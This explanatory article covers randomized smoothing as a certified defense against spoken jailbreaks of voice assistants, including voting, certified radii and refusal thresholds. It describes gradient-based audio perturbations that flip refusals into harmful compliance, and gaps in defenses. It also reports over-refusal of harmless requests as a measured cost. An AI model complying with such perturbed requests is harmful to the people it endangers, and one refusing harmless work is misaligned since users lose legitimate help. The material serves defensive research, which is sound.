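# Randomized smoothing for voice assistants: voting over noised copies of a spoken request

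## Spoken jailbreaks and randomized smoothing for classifiers

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier harder to fool. It adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of an input, classifies them all and returns the most common label. When that label wins by a wide enough margin, there is a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the result. Researchers developed the method on photographs, but it can also run on speech, because a recorded request to a voice assistant is also a long list of numbers. The threat there is the spoken jailbreak, a recording that gets a model to provide harmful help that its safety training should have made it refuse.

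### From sound to reply

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input directly and answers in text or speech. A cascade instead uses a speech recognizer to write a transcript, a text-only language model to answer it, and a synthesizer to read the answer aloud. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) rates the cascade as a strong baseline for many tasks. But the transcript drops the speaker's tone and emotion, errors carry over from one stage to the next, and running several systems in series takes time. *AuRA* (2026) describes the transcript as a bottleneck between speech and language, but says cascades remain practical because they reuse mature recognizers.

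An audio-language model receives a recording as a waveform, a sequence of real numbers that trace the air pressure at the microphone. Five seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second is 80,000 numbers. In the general scheme that Arora and colleagues set out, an encoder condenses the waveform into a shorter sequence of vectors or discrete tokens. An adapter then maps that sequence into the language model's text embedding space, and the language model generates a reply token by token. OpenAI had a model of this kind in 2024, GPT-4o, which accepts any combination of text, audio, image and video, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*. The company's July 2026 voice models, covered in the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), can listen and respond continuously without waiting for the user's turn to end.

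Audio-language models may differ less from cascades than their architecture suggests. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) paired three open audio-language models with cascades built on the same underlying language models and compared their answers one by one. Ultravox agreed with its cascade almost completely when sorting news stories by topic (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). When both got a story wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa also erased the text-predicting directions from the internal states of Ultravox and a second model, Qwen2-Audio, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on every task. Something like a transcript therefore forms inside these models. But an operator cannot read or filter that hidden text as they could a cascade's transcript, and a faint change in the sound can affect the reply without first changing a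 written word.

### Refusal and compliance

When asked aloud how to rob a bank, a safety-trained model refuses, while a jailbroken one complies by starting to list steps. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures these behaviors with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attacked harmful requests that end in an unsafe reply. An evaluator marks a reply unsafe if it materially increases harm or otherwise breaks a stated policy. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Both rates need to be reported because a system that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

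Feng and colleagues played 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to ten open models. Even without an attack, the models on average answered 7.1% of the harmful requests unsafely and refused 17.1% of the harmless ones.

Some replies fit neither category. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) report that a model asked about laundering money replied with a harmless passage about lending money. They therefore count a reply as a jailbreak only if it is both unsafe and relevant to the question.

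### How a faint sound turns a refusal around

Some jailbreaks rely on what the request says, for instance by placing it in a story. Others keep the words and alter the waveform, and randomized smoothing is aimed at these. In the simplest case, the attacker adds a second signal $\delta$ of the same length to the recording $x$, sample by sample, so that the model receives $x + \delta$. Additive noise is the same operation with a random $\delta$.

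The usual measure of the size of $\delta$ is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared samples:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_T^2}$$

This is ordinary straight-line distance, in a space with one dimension per sample. Audio engineers prefer a relative measure, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the speech with the energy of the added sound:

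$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio is measured in decibels, and a higher value means the added sound is fainter relative to the speech. At 0 dB, the speech and the added sound have equal energy. At 60 dB, the speech has a million times the energy of the added sound, and the norm of the added sound is a thousandth of the norm of the speech.

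Adding a very faint signal to a spoken request can be enough to jailbreak a speech model. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate whether raising or lowering each sample in the recording would make the model more likely to begin its reply cooperatively. The attacker adjusts every sample slightly in the direction that helps, then recalculates and repeats. Once the model has begun by agreeing, it tends to go on to answer the request. Peri and colleagues ran this attack on four speech models they had trained themselves, using harmful questions that each model had handled safely. The attack succeeded on 93 to 97% of the questions, with added signals averaging 62 to 68 dB below the speech, which they call barely perceptible.

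They also tried random noise, at 30 and 60 dB. It broke the safety behavior on at most 7.3% of the questions, even though they gave the noise three tries per question and counted any one success. No single sample moves far in either case. In the attack, tens of thousands of tiny movements all push toward the same reply, whereas random movements mostly cancel out. (An older public model, SpeechGPT, was much less steady: random noise alone broke it on 20 to 22% of the questions it had handled safely.)

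Random noise almost never changed a typical refusal in these four models, but carefully chosen noise did. Randomized smoothing exploits this difference. If most of the recordings near an attacked request still lead to a refusal, a vote over them can recover the refusal. Peri and colleagues used a simpler form of this defense. They added noise once and answered that single noised copy, so their method had no vote and no certificate.

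### Voting over noised copies

Smoothing needs a classifier, which assigns every input one label from a fixed list. For a voice assistant, the classifier can be the audio-language model together with a judge, which is a rule or second model that labels the reply "refused" or "complied". Seferis, Wu and colleagues point out in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) that counting each differently worded reply as its own class would make the vote essentially useless.

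1. Draw one random number for each sample in the recording, from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and add the numbers to the recording. The result is a noised copy.
2. Run the classifier on the noised copy and write down the label.
3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are $N$ labels.
4. Return the label with the most votes.

The theory concerns an idealized version of this vote. Write $f$ for the classifier. The smoothed system $g$ returns the label that is most probable over all possible noised copies:

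$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The per-copy probability, $p$, is the probability that a single noised copy gets that winning label. If 95 in every 100 noised copies of a request lead to a refusal in the long run, $p = 0.95$.

A larger $\sigma$ means louder noise, which protects against larger perturbations but also buries the content that the classifier needs. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labeled photographs, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, measured 67% accuracy for the smoothed classifier at $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1$. They had trained the underlying network on noisy photographs, and a voice model may not have had similar training. Billa mixed recordings with the babble of many voices at 0 dB. On two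 of the tasks, the audio-language models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points of accuracy, while a cascade with a noise-hardened recognizer lost 0.5 to 4.2 points across all the tasks where the words alone suffice. Babble is not Gaussian noise, and 0 dB is severe, but it would still be unwise to assume that a voice model understands its noised copies as well as the original.

### The certified radius

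Earlier authors had already proved that smoothing gives some protection. Lecuyer and colleagues did so with tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues then improved the bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the exact one. For two labels, their theorem states that if the winning label has per-copy probability at least $p$, with $p$ above one half, then the smoothed system returns the same label for every perturbation whose L2 norm is smaller than

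$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $R$ is the certified radius, $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the position that has a given share below it. The formula still holds with more than two labels if all the losing labels are grouped into one, so the theorem still applies with a third category for irrelevant replies.

The theorem assumes nothing about how $f$ works. $f$ can be a network of any size, and it can be random, which matters because language models often sample their words. The intuition, according to Seferis and colleagues, is that a small perturbation can change the output of $f$ arbitrarily, but the smoothed system depends on a whole distribution of points, which a small shift cannot change much. The proof gives an exact bound on that change.

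The noised copies of the original recording form a cloud of points centered on $x$. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ of length $d$, the cloud keeps its shape but is centered on $x + \delta$. Leaving randomness aside, the recordings that the classifier labels "refused" make up a region of the space, which is the same for both clouds. We know only that this region holds a share $p$ of the original cloud, so the proof has to find the smallest share of the shifted cloud that such a region could hold.

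Suppose the attacker could also design the region, subject only to its holding a share $p$ of the original cloud. The attacker would want points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the shifted one. To get them, the attacker would rank all points by the ratio of the shifted density to the original density, then fill the region from the lowest ratio upward until it holds a share $p$, stopping at some ratio $t$. Any other region with the same original share has to replace some points with ratios below $t$ with points with ratios above $t$, which raises its share of the shifted cloud. The attacker's region therefore has the smallest possible share of the shifted cloud, which is the worst case for the defender. This is the Neyman-Pearson argument, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 to find the most powerful test for telling two distributions apart.

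For two Gaussian clouds the ranking is very simple. The density ratio at a point $z$ is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^\top z}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}\right)$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. Points with equal ratios form flat sheets at right angles to the perturbation, and the worst possible region is everything on the near side of one such sheet. All the other directions drop out, and a problem in 80,000 dimensions becomes a problem on a line.

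On that line, measure distance from $x$ in units of $\sigma$. The original cloud is a standard bell curve centered at zero, so the sheet has to stand at $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ to leave a share $p$ on its near side. The shifted cloud has its center at $d/\sigma$. Relative to that center the sheet stands at $\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma$, and the share of the shifted cloud on the near side is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

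After a perturbation of size $d$, the per-copy probability of the original label is at least this value. The label stays in the majority as long as the value exceeds one half, which happens exactly when $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the radius in the theorem.

If the refusal probability is $p = 0.95$, the certified radius is $1.645\sigma$, because 95% of a standard bell curve lies below 1.645. A perturbation of size $0.5\sigma$ can lower the refusal probability to 0.87 at worst, and one of size $\sigma$ can lower it to 0.74. At $1.645\sigma$ the lowest possible refusal probability is one half, and the certificate ends. At $2\sigma$ it is 0.36, so an attacker would win the vote against the worst-case classifier.

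These distances are small compared with the noise. The noise in a five-second recording of 80,000 samples has a norm of about $\sigma\sqrt{80{,}000}$, or $283\sigma$, so the largest perturbation the certificate covers in this example is about 45 dB fainter than the added noise.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight. For any perturbation longer than $R$, there is some classifier with the same $p$ whose smoothed label flips, so $p$ alone cannot certify a larger radius. A real classifier is rarely the worst one, and its label may well hold beyond $R$, though without a guarantee. They construct an example in which the smoothed label can never change, although the formula certifies only a small radius.

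### Estimating p, and when to abstain

Computing $p$ exactly for a large network would take infinitely many noised copies, so the certifying procedure estimates it from a sample of $n$ copies. The raw share of votes is not a safe estimate because it can be higher than $p$. If 95 of 100 copies lead to a refusal, the true $p$ might be only 0.90, and putting 0.95 into the formula would then certify a larger radius than the true $p$ supports.

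To fix this, Cohen and colleagues replace $p$ with a cautious lower bound, the 1934 Clopper-Pearson bound. If $k$ of the $n$ copies received the label, the bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more copies would receive it with probability $\alpha$, the accepted risk of error. They set $\alpha = 0.001$, so at most one run in a thousand yields a bound above the true $p$. For 95 refusals in 100 copies, the bound is about 0.845, and the certified radius shrinks from $1.645\sigma$ to about $1.01\sigma$. Even if all 100 copies lead to a refusal, the bound is only 0.933 and the radius $1.50\sigma$. Larger samples narrow the gap between the bound and the observed proportion, and Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noised copies per image.

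They use a small batch of noised copies, 100 in their experiments, only to guess which label is most common, and a separate large batch to measure how often that label occurs. If they used one batch for both, the same chance variation could determine which label is chosen and inflate its measured frequency. Seferis and colleagues restate the procedure with one batch, which is simpler but gives a slightly looser guarantee, because with two labels the chance of a false certificate could rise to as much as $2\alpha$.

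If the lower bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains and returns no certificate. Suppose 60 of 100 copies lead to a refusal. A fair coin flipped 100 times lands heads at least 60 times in about 3% of runs, far more often than the permitted 0.1%. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is about 0.44, so the procedure abstains. The smoothed system's label may still be "refused", but the sample is too small to establish it.

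Answering a request is easier than certifying it, because the system needs only the winning label, not a radius. Cohen and colleagues use a separate routine for this, which compares the top two vote counts and withholds the label when the gap could be due to chance. On ImageNet at $\sigma = 0.25$, it withheld a label on 12% of photographs with $N = 100$ copies and on 1% with $N = 10{,}000$.

Those were ordinary photographs, and an attacker can make close votes much more common. For the earlier request with $p = 0.95$, a perturbation of size $1.5\sigma$ is inside the certified radius, but the companion formula allows it to lower the refusal probability to 0.56. The smoothed system still refuses, as the theorem guarantees, but a plain majority vote over 100 copies would favor compliance about one time in ten.

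## Why voting on exact wording fails

The simplest way to vote on a speech model's output would be to treat every distinct sentence as its own label, without a judge. A vocabulary of $T$ words allows $T^L$ possible sentences of length $L$, so 10,000 words allow $10^{40}$ ten-word sentences. Seferis and colleagues count generated replies the same way, using tokens instead of words.

A huge number of classes would do no harm if most noised copies still produced the same sentence, but a long sentence gives the noise many chances to change a word. Suppose each word comes out unchanged with probability 0.95, independently of the others. A ten-word sentence then survives intact in 60% of copies, a 14-word sentence in 49% and a 50-word sentence in 8%. The certificate requires a per-copy probability above one half, so in this example sentences of 14 or more words cannot be certified, even though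 each word usually comes out unchanged.

Unlike speech recognition, some audio tasks have a short list of possible answers, which avoids the problem. Smoothing research on these tasks continues, for instance in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026).

### A hundred copies, a hundred transcripts

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, tried to protect speech recognizers by smoothing. Most of their experiments used DeepSpeech2, a neural recognizer, on audiobook recordings. They scored the transcripts by word error rate, which is the number of word substitutions, insertions and deletions that separate the transcript from the correct sentence, divided by the number of words in the correct sentence.

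Even with Olivier and Raj's most stable models, and with noise 15 dB below the speech, 100 noised copies typically gave 100 different transcripts. Each transcript then has one vote, so the winner is arbitrary. The most likely transcript must have had a probability below about 2%, because a more likely one would usually have appeared at least twice. Olivier and Raj estimate that finding the most likely transcript with confidence would take thousands of runs.

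Voting over whole transcripts did not reduce the error rate. DeepSpeech2 got 9.7% of words wrong on clean recordings and 27% wrong on a single noised copy at $\sigma = 0.01$. A vote over 100 whole transcripts also got 27% wrong. At $\sigma = 0.02$, the vote got 69% wrong, compared with 63% for a single copy.

They also averaged the recognizer's internal scores over 100 copies before choosing the text, which brought the error at $\sigma = 0.01$ down to 25%. But an attacked recording can produce extremely high scores on some copies, which would then dominate the average, whereas in a vote each copy counts once regardless of its scores.

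Olivier and Raj's text gives $\sigma$ as 0.1 and 0.2, but all their tables use 0.01 and 0.02, which are almost certainly the right values. The text puts the speech 10 to 14 dB above the noise at the lower setting. At 14 dB the speech is five times as strong as the noise, so $\sigma = 0.1$ would require an average (root-mean-square) speech level of 0.5. Normal speech peaks far above its average level, so its peaks would then exceed 1, the maximum on the usual audio scale. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the speech level would be 0.05, which is ordinary.

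### Voting word by word

Voting over whole sentences also optimizes for the wrong thing if the aim is to get few words wrong. In *Finding Consensus in Speech Recognition*, Mangu, Brill and Stolcke (2000) point out that the most likely sentence does not necessarily have the lowest expected word error, and that a recognizer should instead look for the most likely words.

Olivier and Raj did this with ROVER, a program that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built to combine transcripts from several different recognizers. As Fiscus (1997) describes in *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*, ROVER takes one transcript as a base and lines up a second with it using as few edits as possible, leaving an empty slot wherever one of them lacks a word. It merges the remaining transcripts in the same way, one at a time, and then takes a separate vote in each slot.

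Suppose a user says "turn off the kitchen lights" and three noised copies give three different transcripts:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | turn | of | the | kitchen | lights |
| Copy 2 | turn | off | the | chicken | lights |
| Copy 3 | turn | off | (empty) | kitchen | light |
| Vote | turn | off | the | kitchen | lights |

Voting on whole sentences would produce a three-way tie between wrong transcripts. Voting word by word recovers the correct sentence, even though none of the transcripts matches it. This works only if the transcripts are aligned. Without the empty slot, "kitchen" in the third transcript would compete with "the" in the others.

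ROVER's result can depend on the order in which it merges the transcripts, and Fiscus found that simply counting votes often ended in ties. With three recognizers, he had to break 5,320 ties arbitrarily across about 30,000 words. Even so, combining five systems by counting alone gave an error rate of 39.7%, compared with 44.9% to 50.2% for the individual systems.

Those were different recognizers with different weaknesses. Olivier and Raj used one recognizer and let the noise supply the variety. Their word error rates for DeepSpeech2, without any attack, were:

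| Method | $\sigma = 0.01$ | $\sigma = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| One noised copy | 27% | 63% |
| Sentence vote, 100 copies | 27% | 69% |
| ROVER, 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
| Noise-trained model, one copy | 11% | 16% |
| Noise-trained model, ROVER, 16 copies | 9% | 12% |

Sixteen copies with a word vote beat 100 copies with a sentence vote. Going from 16 to 32 copies gained nothing, probably because most copies shared the remaining errors, and no vote can remove those. ROVER's running time also grows faster than the number of transcripts, and Olivier and Raj considered more than 50 impractical.

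Training on noisy data reduced errors more than voting did. One extra pass over DeepSpeech2's training data with noise added cut the error at $\sigma = 0.01$ from 27% to 11%, and the word vote then lowered the error by another two points. For models that were not retrained, the noised audio was passed through a conventional noise-reduction filter before recognition. With this filter and ROVER, a more modern Transformer recognizer had an error of 8.1%, compared with 5.7% on clean recordings without the defense.

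### Results under attack

Olivier and Raj assumed an attacker with full access to the model and knowledge of the defense. Random noise also disturbs the attacker's calculation of which way to move each sample, so an attack that ignores the noise may fail for a reason the attacker could easily fix. Olivier and Raj's adaptive attack averages the calculation over 16 noised copies. Against the trained defense, an added sound 30 dB below the speech caused 39% word error without averaging and 46% with it.

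In Olivier and Raj's targeted attack, the attacker adjusts the added sound until the recognizer transcribes a chosen sentence instead of the spoken one. The attack has no fixed limit on loudness and almost always succeeds eventually, so the useful measure is how loud the added sound has to be. Against undefended DeepSpeech2, the added sound averaged 27 dB below the speech. Against the trained defense, it averaged 14 dB below at $\sigma = 0.01$ and 8 dB below at $\sigma = 0.02$, or about 4.5 and 9 times the amplitude needed without the defense. Olivier and Raj consider added sound hard to perceive when the signal-to-noise ratio is above 20 to 25 dB, so by that standard the attacks that beat the defense were audible.

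An attacker who only wants to ruin the transcript has an easier task. At 30 dB, such attacks raised the undefended model's word error rate to 89%. The trained defense at $\sigma = 0.02$ reduced this to 46%, still far above the 14% it had on the same recordings without an attack. The paper's claim that the defense is robust to all inaudible attacks is therefore justified only for targeted ones.

The word-by-word vote (ROVER) added almost nothing to this resistance. With one noised copy and no vote, the noise-trained model still forced the targeted attack to 14 and 8 dB, and its error under the 30 dB attack at $\sigma = 0.02$ was still 46%. The protection came from the noise and the training, and ROVER made the defended recognizer more accurate on ordinary speech.

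Newer recognizers face the same trade-off. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked the base version of OpenAI's Whisper at 35 dB and raised its word error rate from 3.4% to 90%. Smoothing at $\sigma = 0.02$ cut that to 36% but raised the error rate on clean speech to 9.6%.

### Certifying that a transcript stays close

Since exact transcripts do not repeat, a certificate has to settle for transcripts that are close to some sentence. Olivier and Raj fix a reference sentence $s$ and a tolerance $k$, and label each transcript as close if its word error against $s$ is below $k$. That leaves two labels, and the theorem for classifiers applies directly. Their Proposition 1, written with the noise $\varepsilon$ shown explicitly, states that if

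$$P\big[\text{WER}(f(x+\varepsilon), s) < k\big] \ge p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

then for every perturbation $\delta$ with L2 norm below $R$,

$$P\big[\text{WER}(f(x+\delta+\varepsilon), s) < k\big] > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $R$ is the same certified radius as for any other classifier, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

This guarantee is limited in three ways. The sentence $s$ need not be what the speaker said. Olivier and Raj propose using ROVER's output as $s$, so if the recognizer consistently gets a word wrong, the certificate applies to the wrong word. The proposition also covers the transcript of a typical noised copy, and does not bound what ROVER would return on an attacked recording. Finally, the tolerance does not depend on what the words mean, so with $k = 0.2$, a ten-word command may still contain one wrong word, such as "on" instead of "off".

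Olivier and Raj did not compute any of these certificates. They judged that informative bounds would take tens of thousands of runs per sentence, which was infeasible with a large recognizer on their single graphics card. More computing power would only partly help. If 100,000 noised copies of a five-second recording all gave transcripts close to $s$, with $\sigma = 0.01$ and speech 14 dB above the noise, the certified radius would be about $3.8\sigma$. That radius covers added sounds roughly 51 dB fainter than the speech. The targeted attack on the undefended recognizer used sounds only 27 dB fainter, so the certificate would stop well short of the range where Olivier and Raj measured a benefit.

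### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) gives a more general way to certify closeness. It works for any output with a suitable distance, such as images, sets or text. The smoothed system returns the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs from noised copies, rather than the most common output. A few extreme outputs cannot pull this center far away, as they could an average.

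Suppose that a ball of radius $R$ (now a distance between outputs) around the original center still contains more than half of the outputs after any permitted perturbation. Kumar and Goldstein prove that the attacked input's center is then at most $2R$ from the original center. The attacked input's center is the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of its outputs. That ball has a radius of at most $R$, since the ball around the original center already contains more than half. The two balls must overlap, because one contains more than half of the outputs and the other contains at least half. Any output in the overlap is within $R$ of both centers, so the centers are at most $2R$ apart.

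The ball must initially contain at least 84% of the outputs to keep half of them after a perturbation of length $\sigma$, by the same bell-curve formula as before. Finding the true center is too hard, so the procedure picks the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which loosens the bound to $3R$. By default, Kumar and Goldstein used 10,000 noised copies to find the center and a million to certify it.

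For the word-error certificate, Olivier and Raj choose how far the transcript may stray and compute how large a perturbation is safe. Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing does the reverse, bounding how far the output returned by the smoothed system can move under a perturbation of a given size. Olivier and Raj thought center smoothing might give a tighter bound for speech, but left the question open. Its proof needs a symmetric distance, and word error rate isn't symmetric because it depends on which sentence is the reference. The number of word edits could be used instead.

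Kumar and Goldstein tested the method only on images. For a face detector, they could typically guarantee that the box drawn on an attacked photograph overlapped the original box by at least 80%. This worked because the boxes from noised photographs were close together. If the outputs are far apart, $R$ is large and almost any output satisfies the guarantee.

### One correct transcript, many good replies

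The transcripts of a noised request are all damaged versions of one correct sentence. The noise spoils different words in different copies, so the correct word tends to win the vote at its position. Replies have no common original, because an assistant can refuse to explain a bank robbery in sentences that share no words, such as "I can't help with that", "Robbing banks puts people in danger" and "Let's discuss something legal instead". ROVER would splice these refusals into nonsense, and center smoothing based on word edits would need a ball so large that its bound excluded nothing.

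Voting over text from language models has the same problem. Self-consistency, a common technique, has a model solve a problem several times and selects the most frequent answer. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) notes that this compares only the final answers and ignores the reasoning before them, which works when the answer is a single number. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) gives an example where the answer is a list of names and no two responses match exactly. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) adapts voting to free-form answers by counting the stretches of text they share, but the answers must still have some wording in common.

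Replies can vary even when the recording is the same. Language models usually draw each token at random, and turning this randomness off does not always make their replies repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to changes in server load. The load affects how many requests the server processes together, which can change the order in which it adds numbers and therefore the rounding. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

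Opposite replies can also have similar wording. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" differ by one word, a word error of 20%, so a certificate with a tolerance of 25% would count them as the same. Seferis and colleagues therefore use a second model to group replies by meaning before counting the votes.

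## How a reply becomes a vote, and which reply is returned

Each noised copy of a request gets its own reply, but the user can hear only one. The usual way of choosing it comes from SmoothLLM, a defense for text chatbots (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025). SmoothLLM targets jailbreak prompts that end in a string of odd characters, which an automated search has tuned to make the model comply. Changing a tenth of the string's characters could push the attack's success rate below 1%, so SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and holds a vote on the replies.

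### From N replies to one

For a spoken request, the procedure is:

1. Make $N$ noised copies, store the model's reply to each, and have the judge label every reply "refused" or "complied".
2. Work out the share of replies labeled "complied". If it is above a threshold $\gamma$, the outcome is "complied". Otherwise it is "refused".
3. Pick one reply at random from those whose label matches the outcome, and play it to the user.

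If $J(y_i)$ is 1 when reply $y_i$ complies and 0 when it refuses, the outcome is

$$V = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(y_i) > \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Robey and colleagues normally set $\gamma$ to one half. A tie then counts as a refusal, so with only two copies ($N = 2$), a single refusal decides the outcome. In their test of that setting, the attack's success rate on Vicuna, an open chatbot, fell from 98% to between 14% and 40%, depending on how they scrambled the characters.

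SmoothLLM changes a fixed percentage of the characters, while Gaussian noise slightly changes every sample in the recording, with $\sigma$ setting the amount of noise as the percentage does in SmoothLLM. Both methods spread the changes across the whole input because the defender does not know where the attack is. The later steps stay the same if the model answers in text. If it answers in speech, the judge needs either a transcript or the ability to process audio, and the assistant cannot start speaking until the vote is over.

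### Voting favors whichever side is ahead

Suppose each noised copy of a harmful request leads to a refusal with probability $r$. The noise is fresh each time, so the copies are independent, and nine copies produce a refusing majority with probability

$$\sum_{j=5}^{9} \binom{9}{j} r^j (1-r)^{9-j}$$

When a single noised copy has a refusal chance of $r = 0.8$, the majority of replies are refusals 98% of the time, so voting does much better than using one copy. For $r = 0.4$, the majority are refusals only 27% of the time, which is worse than the 40% for one copy. Adding copies widens the gap, and with 25 copies the 27% falls to 15%.

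Voting therefore helps only if the noise has already broken the attack in more than half of the copies. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derive a similar condition for text. To get a refusal with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, they ask for

$$r \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}}$$

The bound is loose for votes over few copies, although they call it tight. For nine copies and a 95% chance of refusal, it requires $r = 0.91$, whereas the exact sum reaches 95% at $r = 0.75$.

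### Choosing the threshold

Raising $\gamma$ makes refusal easier. At the extreme, $\gamma = (N-1)/N$, the system complies only if every copy complies, so one refusal is enough to refuse the request. With nine copies, the chance that the system refuses is:

| Refusal chance per copy | $\gamma = 1/2$ (5 refusals needed) | $\gamma = 2/3$ (3 needed) | $\gamma = 8/9$ (1 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
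| 0.4 | 27% | 77% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 5% | 61% |
| 0.02 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 17% |

If the upper two rows are attacked harmful requests and the lower two are harmless ones, the one-refusal rule stops nearly all the attacks. But it also refuses a harmless request 61% of the time if each copy has a 10% chance of being refused. Requiring three refusals is a reasonable compromise here.

The threshold also affects the certificate. In the idealized system with unlimited copies, a refusal stands as long as its probability stays above $1 - \gamma$. By the bell-curve formula for classifiers, the certified radius of a refusal becomes

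$$R = \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma)\right]$$

With $p = 0.95$, raising $\gamma$ from one half to two thirds extends the radius from $1.645\sigma$ to about $2.08\sigma$. The certified radius of a compliant reply shrinks by the same amount, so an attacker could more easily get harmless requests refused.

How many harmless requests a low threshold for refusal blocks depends on whether a model's refusals vary between copies of the same request. The models that Feng and colleagues tested refused 17.1% of harmless requests on average. If every harmless request had that chance of refusal on each copy, the one-refusal rule would refuse 82% of them, and a majority vote only 1%. If the models instead always refused the same 17.1% of requests, both rules would refuse exactly 17.1%. Real models probably fall between these two cases, and some refuse far more harmless requests to begin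 with. *SpeechJBB* (2026), a benchmark of spoken requests, reports that the models SALMONN and Flamingo declined 61.8% and 35.0% of harmless requests in a single language.

Noise may also cause refusals specific to audio. *AOR-Bench* (2026) covers requests whose words seem harmful but whose background sounds show that the situation is legitimate. If the added noise drowns out those sounds, the assistant may refuse because only the alarming words remain.

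Erase-and-Check, a text defense, already uses a one-flag rule. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes it as erasing different stretches of a prompt, running a safety filter on each shortened version, and declaring the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of them. Lin and colleagues compared it with SmoothLLM on Vicuna, using persuasive jailbreak prompts written by another language model. The attack succeeded 98% of the time without a defense, 52% with SmoothLLM and 6% with Erase-and-Check. Both defenses roughly halved the model's accuracy at following harmless instructions, from 38.1% to 19.8% and 19.3%. These results don't show how much of Erase-and-Check's advantage comes from the one-flag rule, because the two methods also differ in how they alter the prompt and in whether they label the prompt or the reply.

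### Which copy the user hears

SmoothLLM returns a complete reply to a single copy, so it never splices sentences together as ROVER would. But the model may have misheard a name or number in that copy because of the added noise. A user who asks for a train to Reading could hear a fluent answer about Redding, because the vote labels both answers "complied".

When the outcome is "complied", Lin and colleagues avoid this by returning the reply to the original prompt. When the outcome is "refused", they return one of the refusals at random. Their best version scored 36.7% at following instructions on Vicuna, close to the 38.1% scored without a defense. That version also repairs the scrambled prompts before the model answers them, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the return rule.

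This rule can fail when the request is spoken. Suppose an attacker hides a faint sound in a harmless question about bank opening hours, and the sound makes the assistant read out a fraudulent phone number. All nine noised copies get an ordinary answer, so the outcome is "complied". The system then returns its reply to the original recording, and that reply contains the fraudulent number. A reply to a noised copy would probably have been safe.

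Robey and colleagues describe a variant with a similar problem. It sets $\gamma$ to $(N-1)/N$ and returns the model's reply to the unaltered prompt if the vote is that the prompt did not cause a jailbreak. Taken literally, this would undo the defense, because one safe reply among the copies would be enough for the user to receive the reply to the intact attack. Yet they report attack success rates about as low as with the normal vote. Either they used a different rule in the experiment from the one in the text, or they scored the vote and not the returned reply.

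### Four ways to label a reply

**Refusal phrases.** The judge that needs the least computation searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI", and counts the reply as a jailbreak if it finds none. Robey and colleagues used two such lists, one for open models and a longer one for closed models. Neither list contains "I can't help with that", so both would count this refusal as a jailbreak. The list for open models contains "As an", so a harmful reply containing "As an example" would count as a refusal. Lists can be extended, but Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) consider it intractable to list every possible refusal (*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*).

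**Safety classifiers.** A model tuned for the purpose, such as Llama Guard, can label each reply harmful or harmless. These labels do not separate refusals from harmless answers. Suppose that four of nine copies of a harmless request lead to refusals and five to good answers. All nine replies are harmless, so a random choice among them would return a refusal 44% of the time. If the labels were "refused" and "complied" instead, "complied" would win the vote five to four, and the system would always return an answer.

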